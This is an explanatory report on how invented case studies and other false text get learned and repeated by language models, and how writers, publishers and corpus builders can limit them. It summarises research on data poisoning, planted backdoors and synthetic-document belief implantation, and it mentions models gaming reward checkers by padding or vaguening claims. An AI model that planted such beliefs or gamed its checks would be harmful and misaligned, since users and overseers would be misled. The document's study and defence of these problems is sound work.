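Some evidence supports each half of the hypothesis. The medical study found that rare true findings disappeared. For the other half, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-training for reasoning made models better at recalling false statements they had produced themselves, by 4.83% on average. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions and occurred even when the model had later abandoned the false statement. But these models were trained on their own answers to questions, not on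 web pages written by other models.

The nearest thing to a combined test is Le's experiment with 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned some people hundreds of times, but half of the 2,000 only about once. Over ten generations, with 30% fresh text in each, the later models named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. The test always took the most probable city as the answer, so the models couldn't decline to answer. Nobody had moved in this version, so every wrong answer was a city where the person had never lived.

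In other versions people did move, and the models often gave an old address. When 40% of the people moved in each generation, the later models named an outdated city for 8% of them, or 21% if each model also inherited its predecessor's weights. This shows that false information can survive by copying, but an old address was once true. Le measured how often answers were correct or outdated, and those two numbers can't show whether the models kept repeating a city that was never right, as they would a stock invention.

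Nobody seems to have tested the full hypothesis with case studies. A researcher could adapt Le's design by starting with true cases that appear a known number of times and having each model write explainers that need an example. In every generation, she would count how many of the original cases survive and how often each invented one recurs. She should include several companies' models, since *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few studies have looked at models that learn from one another. Mixing their output might dilute the inventions that one model often repeats, but not if all the models tend to invent the same details, such as an expert named Dr Sarah Chen.

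## Whether a model learns a particular invented case

A model can be unable to repeat anything from a page in its training corpus. When a model trains on the sentence "A hospital in Leeds fitted a bell to every gel dispenser", the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that those words become slightly more likely. Training on millions of other passages then changes the same weights and undoes much of that increase.

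### How a fact enters the weights

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured these gains and losses in OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and saved copies from partway through training. The researchers resumed pretraining from those copies and added 120 passages about invented things, such as "the fortieth government of Mars". They trained the model on each passage either once, ten times in the same words, or ten times with new wording each time, with 100 training steps (updates of the weights) between repetitions.

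After each reading, the probability of the right words jumped and then sank again. The decline followed a regular pattern:

share of the gain lost between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

The model therefore lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the copy of the model from the middle of training, a for sentences taken directly from the passages was 0.25 after identical readings and 0.21 after reworded ones. Identical readings produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and the two groups were about level by step 2,000. Deduplication therefore leaves reworded repetition, which the model forgets more slowly.

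The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo learned more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter version. But a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned new facts no faster than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that there is a "learnability threshold", meaning that a model will never learn a fact, however long it trains, if the exposures are so far apart that each gain vanishes before the next. They inferred this from the forgetting curves and didn't test it directly.

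To measure how much a model can store, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small GPT-2 models on made-up biographies in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), showing them each fact 1,000 times. The models stored at most about 2.3 bits of knowledge per parameter, and near-perfect recall was possible up to about 1.8. The researchers chose the number of exposures, so 1,000 isn't the minimum needed to learn a fact. But the result suggests that models have enough capacity to store invented cases. If a case study takes 100 bits and larger models can also store 1.8 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters has room for about 126 million case studies.

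### One page or hundreds

A rough calculation shows how much the number of copies could matter. It uses made-up numbers and these assumptions:

- Training lasts a million steps, and the pages with the story are spread evenly over them.
- Each reading doubles the odds that the model will complete "The hospital in Leeds fitted every gel dispenser with a" with "bell".
- The gain fades in the pattern that Chang and colleagues found, and reaches zero after 50,000 steps.
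- Gains from different readings add up, and a model that never read the story would have odds of 1 to 10,000.

Only 5% of the readings fall within the last 50,000 steps, and on average about 9% of the gain from these remains at the end of training. Each page therefore contributes about 0.0046 of the gain from a fresh reading.

| Pages with the story | Fresh readings' worth left | Odds of "bell" |
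|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | about 1 to 10,000 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 1 to 9,100 |
| 300 | 1.4 | 1 to 3,800 |
| 3,000 | 14 | 1.5 to 1 |

A story on one obscure page has a 95% chance of leaving no trace in the model. Even 300 pages barely help here, but 3,000 make "bell" the most likely ending, because the doublings compound. The result depends heavily on how long the gain lasts. If the gain took 500,000 steps to fade instead of 50,000, 300 pages would bring the odds of "bell" to about 1 to 4.

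The prompt in the calculation also names the hospital, which makes the case easy to recall. Someone who asks for an example of a reminder that changed people's habits gives no such cue, so the model would have to produce the story about the bells rather than the one about Semmelweis or any other.

Newer evidence suggests that a larger corpus does not always dilute the effect of a few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus had 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. This result may not carry over to invented case studies. A trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else, so ordinary text may do little to overwrite it, whereas a story about a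 hospital trial shares most of its words with thousands of genuine ones.

### Planting false facts on purpose

The clearest evidence that false text can change what a model writes comes from researchers who deliberately added it to training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular public corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors, yet scored as well on the usual medical tests as models trained without the misinformation. For vaccines, the 0.001% came to 2,000 articles and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. That figure measures harmful content in general, not whether a model could retell any one of the 2,000 articles.

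Synthetic document finetuning tests one claim at a time. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false claims and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

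They tested whether the model would use the claim as well as repeat it. When asked to write code for a smart oven, the model tended to build in the wrong temperature. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the implanted claims survived both challenges, and the models often defended them with details from the invented documents. Giving a reasoning model more time to think didn't help it reject the claims either.

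How well a claim held depended mainly on how plausible it was to begin with:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, and looked like true knowledge inside the model |
| An earlier event that the training data contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held, and three of five looked like true knowledge |
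| A technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, but looked different inside the model |
| A contradiction of basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny |

The comparison inside the model used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to separate true statements from false ones. The gravity claim failed, although the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. When asked to find the mistake in a text, it identified the law as false. An invented case study, such as one about bells on gel dispensers in Leeds, resembles the first two rows more than the last because it doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned.

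The apparent authority of the documents hardly mattered. Models learned the claims about equally well when Slocum and colleagues replaced fictional institutions with famous ones or removed all the institutions. An invented case that gets past the filters might therefore teach a model about as much from a roofer's blog as from a consulting report. Research agents that find a false document through search, by contrast, give more weight to prestigious sources.

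Variety mattered more, since models trained only on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions in line with the false claim but applied it much less often elsewhere. This may explain a result in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), in which Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on repetitive statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But in a game where a fixed program picked a capital using the model's yes-or-no answers, the program chose the false one only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. Hundreds of near-copies of a press release might likewise teach a model to recite a case without changing much of its other advice.

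### A story that outlasts its numbers

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used a real rumour with the structure of an altered case study. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting them.

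The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers contained the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson.

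Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests. A checker who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones. A search for "40% more gel" could likewise miss false answers about the hospital in Leeds if a model kept the bells but changed the percentage. In a follow-up, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately, and the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false story even next to the correct figure of 24.

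Correcting a falsehood can also leave damage. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones, the models again preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the game they were right only 10.8% of the time, no better than chance, while models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they would on the web. This part of the study used only one model.

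### Why planting overstates accidental pollution

These experiments were designed to make the false text matter, and they gave it a far larger share of the training data than an accidental invention would have:

| Experiment | False text | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | 2,000 articles | 0.001% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 100 passages | 1.76% |
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 documents | About half of the documents |

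Even the smallest share, 0.001%, is large in a modern corpus. In 10 trillion tokens, it amounts to 100 million tokens, or 200,000 pages of 500 tokens each, all pushing the model in the same direction. In other runs, described in the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the 31.4 billion tokens the models read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also uses 40,000 documents per claim, which at about 500 tokens each is 20 million tokens on a subject such as cakes or concrete.

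Slocum and colleagues found that a model typically learned a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents that repeated it, but only a handful of articles are known to have repeated any one of KPMG's doubtful claims.

Timing matters too. In synthetic document finetuning, the false documents come last, so no later pretraining can wear them away. An invented case on the web can turn up at any point among trillions of tokens. The bushfire models showed some of this fading even within a short experiment, as replies that gave the number 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48 while training continued. (Most of the later replies still gave a number that was far too high.)

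Slocum and colleagues also had a model revise the planted documents to agree with one another and state the claim directly, and both changes helped models trained on them learn the claim. People who unknowingly repeat an invented story, by contrast, change the details or mention it only in passing.

Planted text faces further obstacles in real corpora. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that only a very small share of text planted in public web comments would survive crawling and filtering. When they trained models on planted text, later instruction training weakened its effect, especially in the larger models.

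But the experiments may overstate how many copies a model needs to learn a plausible invention. Many of the planted claims had to displace something the model had already learned, such as the usual temperature for baking a cake, while a story about an unknown hospital has nothing to displace. Slocum and colleagues could also use far fewer different documents for the more plausible claims if the model trained on each one more often. And in their tests with models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the false claims took hold at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones.

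### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an error that got into models without anybody planting it. It sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. ZME Science traces it to two papers from the 1950s and to errors in scanning printed pages into digital text. *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI* (Abel, 2025) also mentions a mistranslation, and reports that the phrase reached more than two dozen published papers and that language models have repeated it.

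*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (The Conversation, 2025) calls the phrase a "digital fossil" because AI systems preserve and reinforce it. The phrase is good evidence that models can learn an accidental error from text, since neither a person nor a model has an obvious reason to invent a nonsensical technique. An invented case study would be harder to trace because it makes sense, so a model could easily produce a similar one on its own.

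The history of the phrase is also a reason for caution about using odd mistakes to trace a text's source. According to ZME Science, the phrase arose twice in completely different contexts, so two documents that share it may not have a common source. The history also doesn't show how many copies had to be in a model's training data before the model repeated the phrase. Without that number, we can't predict whether a model will learn the case of the bells in Leeds.

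### Whether a label survives training

If labels worked, a model trained on a story labelled "this patient is fictional" could learn it as fiction. Slocum and colleagues tested something similar by putting a notice at the top of every training document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a second version, the notice also identified the false parts.

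The notices weakened claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the one about gravity, but made little or no difference to more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it cited the notice and identified the document as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that either the model doesn't use this ability during training, or it identifies the document as false and absorbs the content anyway.

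The result is less surprising given how training works. Training rewards a model for predicting each next word on the page, including the words of the notice at the top and the "450" in the recipe, whatever the notice says.

Another kind of label did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true, apparently because it had learned to give the false answers only when told to pretend. A notice that a document is false doesn't tie the false answers to an instruction.

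The corrected bushfire posts, which come from a different experiment, changed the false statement instead of adding a warning above it, and models trained on them rarely told the arson story. This suggests that a correction that repeats an invented case in full under the heading "this is false" may teach a model the case, and that one stating what really happened is less likely to.

Neither study tested the label explainers use most, a word like "imagine" inside the story. "Imagine a ward sister called Maria" might work better than a notice because it changes the sentence the model learns, or its effect might fade after a few paragraphs in which Maria is described like a real person. Someone could test this with the Slocum team's method by planting the same story with "imagine" in the first sentence, in every paragraph, or not at all.

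### Telling training, retrieval and invention apart

Suppose a chatbot tells a user about the bells in Leeds, and an explainer with the same story has been online for two years. The model may have learned the story in training, found the page through search, or made the story up afresh. These tests would help to tell which:

| Test | If it came from training | If it came from retrieval | If the model invented it |
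|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log of pages the software fetched | The story isn't in them | The story is in them | The story isn't in them |
| Turn search off and ask many times | It keeps coming back | It disappears | It may change or keep coming back |
| Ask an older model, without search, whose training data predate the page | It doesn't tell the story | It doesn't tell the story | It may tell the story too |
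| Train two otherwise identical models, one without the page and its copies | Only the model trained on them tells it | Neither tells it without search | Both may tell it |

Retrieval is the easiest to establish, at least for the company that runs the chatbot, because its software can record every passage it gives the model. Outsiders can only look at the links in the answer or turn search off.

Arguing with the chatbot is a much weaker test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) finds that, when challenged, models abandon false facts supplied in a prompt more readily than those learned from 10,000 training documents. This is true even after training meant to make models accept what the prompt states. But a model might also abandon a story it had just invented, so backing down doesn't show where the story came from.

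Without search, the main difficulty is telling memory from invention. A match in one general detail is weak evidence of memory, because many hospitals have gel dispensers and many invented trials halve infections. *FictionalQA* (2025), a set of questions about fictional documents, guards against this by testing a model on each question with and without the document. If the model can answer without the document, the question is guessable, and a right answer is poor evidence that a model learned anything from that document.

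The same approach works for a case study. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on the page would generate Leeds in 2% of attempts, 2018 in 10%, bells in 0.1% and "40% more gel" in 5%. If the choices are independent, it would match all four about once in 10 million attempts, so a full match would be strong evidence that the story was in its training data.

Those choices may be strongly related if a model wrote the page. The tendencies that led it to put bells in Leeds could lead it, or a related model, to do so again without being trained on the page. The older model is therefore an important comparison. If the story appears in 12 of 100 answers from the older model and 13 of 100 from the newer one, the page probably contributed nothing. If it never appears in the older model's answers, training on the page becomes a more plausible explanation, although a true rate of about 3% could still produce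 zero in 100.

Two versions of a chatbot differ in many other ways, so training the same model with and without the page would give the strongest evidence. The bushfire study shows why this control is useful. When asked how many people police had charged, models trained on neutral text, without the misleading posts, often answered 133. Without that comparison, the same number from models trained on the posts could have been taken for a garbled version of 183.

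A single case study can also combine more than one of these routes. KPMG's account of Verbund, for example, added households and AI agents to details from a real press release. If a research tool wrote it, as GPTZero suspects, the tool's log might show that it fetched the press release. The model could then have taken the households and agents from another page in the log, drawn them from something it partly learned in training, or made them up to fit a report about AI agents.

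## How to keep invented cases out of explainers

A writer can avoid most invented cases by deciding what an example is for before asking a chatbot to supply one. A hypothetical is enough to make an idea clear, but showing that something can be done requires a real case with a source, and showing that it usually works requires a study. Often the paragraph doesn't need an example.

### Hypotheticals that keep their label

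A hypothetical is safe only while readers can see that it is one. The label should be in the same sentence as the event, because an editor, a search tool or a training filter can separate a note at the foot of the page from the story. Verbs such as "would" can repeat the label in every sentence that follows. The writer should also leave out details that make a case look documented, such as a real organisation, a year or an exact percentage.

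A writer who needs evidence should find the source before she writes the case. If she starts with the claim and then looks for a hospital to fit it, she will be tempted to change what the hospital did. It is safer to open the source, copy the sentence that supports the case into her notes, and write from those notes. If she uses a chatbot to draft, she can give it the notes and tell it to add nothing.

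KPMG's story about Verbund shows the difference, because a real press release lies behind it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Probably fabricated (KPMG's claim in short) | Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, uses AI agents that shift power between solar, hydro and stored energy by themselves. |
| Labelled hypothetical | Imagine an electricity company with AI agents that could shift power between solar panels, dams and batteries by themselves. If clouds covered the panels, the agents would draw on the batteries instead. |
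| Written from the source | The Austrian electricity company VERBUND has invested in Qurrent, a Swedish startup. According to VERBUND's press release, Qurrent's platform uses AI to control solar panels and batteries for businesses in real time. |

The hypothetical shows what an agent might do without making anyone look good or bad. The sourced version is duller and can't support a claim about agents because it no longer mentions them. In a report on agentic AI, the editor should cut it or look for a better case.

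### Instructions to the model

A prompt can tell the model what to write when it can't cite a real case, for example: "Include a real case only if you can cite a source for it. Otherwise write 'no documented case found'." This probably helps, but models don't always follow such instructions. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

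*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Qwen 80B tended to decline questions when its confidence fell below about 67.5%, even with no threshold in the prompt. When given a threshold, the model responded to it but gave too much weight to its own confidence. At confidence levels above 50%, it answered more readily than a perfectly calibrated model would. A writer who asks for cases the model is "90% sure of" may therefore get some that fall short of 90%.

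Asking a model to be brief may help, but the evidence is indirect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. Cutting a case from five details to two would also raise the chance that it is entirely right from 33% to 64%, if each detail independently had an 80% chance of being right. But a model told to be brief might also drop the word "imagine", which tells readers that a case is hypothetical.

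### Checking that links work

Retrieval gives a model real pages to cite, but some of the links it writes lead nowhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) counted a link as hallucinated if the page didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Ten AI systems were tested, and between 3% and 13% of their links met that definition, depending on the system. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search, though the agents differed (13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's).

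Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that vanished before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated, making them too high.

They then gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests whether a link works and looks for an archived copy. The models answered 435 questions and could replace any link the program rejected.

| Model | Broken links without the program | Broken links with it | Links it couldn't classify |
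|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the last column includes some broken links. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, about 2% more of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude were broken, and the true rate after correction was nearer 3% than 1%. The paper also gives 1.8% as GPT-5.1's rate of nonexistent links alone, which is consistent with the 0.6% figure only if the two count different sets of links.

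The program is useful only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called it repeatedly but kept proposing links the program had already rejected, and 48 hallucinated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

### Checking that sources support the case

A working link shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the case. The page KPMG seems to have cited for JR East's AI agents is real but doesn't mention AI, so a link checker would miss the problem. Automatically replacing dead links could even make invented cases harder to spot. An editor who clicks on a dead link for an invented hospital trial will become suspicious, but she may not if the model has replaced it with a live page about hand gel. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement links supported the claims.

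A second pass can compare each claim with the text of its source to check whether the source supports it. Rao and colleagues mention SemanticCite, a tool that does this and classifies citations with 84% accuracy. If an explainer had 30 claims, six of them unsupported, and the tool were 84% accurate on both kinds, it would flag about five of the six unsupported claims and about four of the 24 supported ones. That would help an editor choose what to check first, but one unsupported claim would still get through. The tool also needs access to the source, so it can't check a case that cites nothing.

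### A penalty for wrong answers

Prompts and tools work around a model's habit of guessing. Developers can try to change the habit itself. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and score answers accordingly:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t ÷ (1 − t) |

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

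p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score simplifies to 4p − 3. A guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, one with a 75% chance breaks even, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which must be a slip, since guessing would then pay at anything above 67%.)

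The same rule could apply to a case study if leaving it out counts as "I don't know" and any false detail counts as a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a case with five independent details would then be worth including only if each detail were at least 94% likely to be right (0.944⁵ ≈ 0.75). If the hospital were almost certain to be right but the percentage were not, it would be better to omit the percentage. Kalai and colleagues list omitting details, hedging and asking questions among the ways to signal doubt.

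*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the rule, with 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. It warns that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A model that is 90% confident in a story with a 30% chance of being true will still include it.

Several teams have trained models with penalties for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method, TruthRL, that deducts one point for every wrong answer, which fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Another earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method lets the user set the threshold, and in its experiments the method largely preserved the models' general abilities.

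*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a probability with each answer, so that the user can discard answers below her own threshold. One version of its reward is:

reward = c − (stated probability − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the squared term takes away 0.24 points on average when the model states 60% and 0.40 when it states 100%, so the model scores better by stating the true chance. These methods suit questions with one answer that a program can mark, and a case study is harder to mark.

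### What accuracy costs in detail

Training a model for accuracy in long answers can teach it to write very little. Chen and colleagues at Meta found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were supported learned to give short answers, since one correct fact scores as well as fifty. Rewarding detail as well led to padding. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

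Their final reward had three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. R is 1 if another model rates the answer above one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of that rating. Across six tests of long answers, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more supported facts and were no less helpful overall.

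The training needed fast checking, so the team cut the time VeriScore takes per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. But VeriScore might ignore a claim about "a mid-sized hospital", so a model trained to score well on it could learn to leave its invented hospitals unnamed rather than stop inventing them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured the trade-off with two small models. They wrote a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover, then trained the models with different rewards:

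| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
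| Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of clean answers, but the answers covered less of what people had asked for, and Qwen won creative writing comparisons half as often. The mixed reward avoided these drawbacks but lost much of the accuracy gain, especially for Qwen.

The checklist rows point to a risk for anyone who commissions explainers. If the checklist includes "gives a real-world example" and nobody checks the example, the requirement can lead a model to invent one. A house template can lead human writers to do the same.

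None of the rewards helped when models wrote biographies from memory. The share of fully supported answers stayed near zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limits of what the models knew about the people. Training can teach a model to leave out a hospital trial it doesn't know, but the model needs a source to describe that trial correctly.

### Duties of the publisher

A publisher benefits from a vivid case immediately, but if the case is false, someone else usually has to deal with it later. Naming a person responsible for each text puts some of that burden back on the publisher. For every real case, that person should keep the source's address, a saved copy, the sentence that supports the central claim and the date of the check. With these records, KPMG could have quickly worked out which of its cases had support.

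Publishers should correct a faulty report at its original address rather than delete it, because deletion leaves its copies as the only versions online. Search tools can then find the correction, and a later crawl may pick it up in place of the old page. The correction should state exactly which cases were wrong and what really happened, without retelling the false story in full. The publisher should then search for a distinctive detail from the story and write to everyone who repeated it. For KPMG's figure of 55%, that would mean contacting the few trade sites that copied it.

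Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations, and people acting professionally, to label text that they generate or alter with AI and publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), an article comparing the effects of diets on a disease needs a label, as does a listed company's report to investors, unless the exception for human review applies. A consultant's advice to a client doesn't need one, nor does a summary that only the chatbot's user can see. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

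A recent amendment may have left some publishers unsure when the rule on text applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes its main change as a delay for high-risk AI systems, but it did not delay the rule on text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period under Article 50 was for the machine-readable marks that AI systems must add to their output, and it covered systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Publishers don't have to label text they published before 2 August, but they must label text written earlier but published after that date.

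A publisher can leave out the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, fact-checking is a "minimum requirement" of human review. Spell-checking and review by another AI system don't count. The exception no longer applies if somebody uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor signs off. Readers should also be able to easily find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible, though the name may be that of a role instead of a person. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes a voluntary code from June 2026 that commits its signatories to policies for such review.

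The exception gives publishers a reason to check facts, because those who do can avoid the label. But the label concerns who or what wrote the text, so an explainer full of invented cases could carry it and comply with Article 50, as could a carefully sourced one. An unlabelled text may also contain invented cases that an editor missed or a human writer made up. Labelled or not, an explainer still needs a word such as "imagine" wherever a case is hypothetical.

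### Choices for builders of training corpora

Developers who want fewer invented cases in a corpus can remove AI-written text, record where each page came from or check the claims.

Removing AI text is the easiest fix, but it selects pages by how they were written rather than by whether their cases are real. With 230 AI-written pages in every 1,000, a filter with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram would remove about 167 of them and leave 63. It would also remove about 35 pages that people wrote. The filter would lose true cases that a nurse had asked a chatbot to tidy up, and it would keep the Canadian journal's fictional patients.

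Provenance records let developers act once somebody exposes an invented case, though they don't identify one in advance. When the journal announced that 138 columns were fictional, a developer with good records could have found those columns and dropped them before the next training run. Developers should use the records to decide what goes into training. Adding them to the text as warnings would probably do little, since the models that Slocum and colleagues trained absorbed plausible falsehoods despite notices at the top of every document.

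Checking claims addresses the problem directly but takes far more computing. A system that checked one page every five seconds would need about 1,200 years to get through the 7.4 billion general English pages in Microsoft's corpus. Ten thousand such systems would need about 43 days. They would also count copies of a story as confirmation and could check little about unnamed hospitals.

Claim checking is probably most useful on pages that developers plan to repeat many times in training, and on synthetic textbooks. Developers also control the prompts for synthetic textbooks, so they can supply checked cases or ask for a hypothetical that is clearly presented as one in every paragraph.

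### A time budget for six cases

Suppose an editor receives an explainer with six case studies, each with five atomic claims. She needs five minutes to check a claim, about the pace of HalluHard's annotators. Two of the cases only illustrate an idea. The other four serve as evidence, and one of those fails the check on its central claim. The remaining times in this example are guesses.

| Task | Minutes |
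|---|---|
| Decide what each of the six cases is for (2 minutes each) | 12 |
| Rewrite two as labelled hypotheticals (5 minutes each) | 10 |
| Check the central claim of the other four | 20 |
| Cut the one that fails and mend the paragraph | 5 |
| Check the other four claims in each of the three survivors | 60 |
| Write to one organisation | 10 |
| Record sources and verdicts for three cases (3 minutes each) | 9 |
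| **Total** | **126** |

Checking all 30 claims would take her 150 minutes, not counting the time to write to anyone or record anything. If the sources are obscure and each claim takes ten minutes to check, her total rises from 126 minutes to 206. These totals exclude the days she may wait for the organisation to reply.

With only an hour, she would do better to spend 12 minutes sorting the cases, 28 checking and recording the most important one, and the last 20 cutting the other five or turning them into hypotheticals. If she spread her time evenly instead, she could check two claims in each case, which would leave 18 unchecked. If each of those has a 90% chance of being right, independently, the chance that all 18 are right is about 15%.
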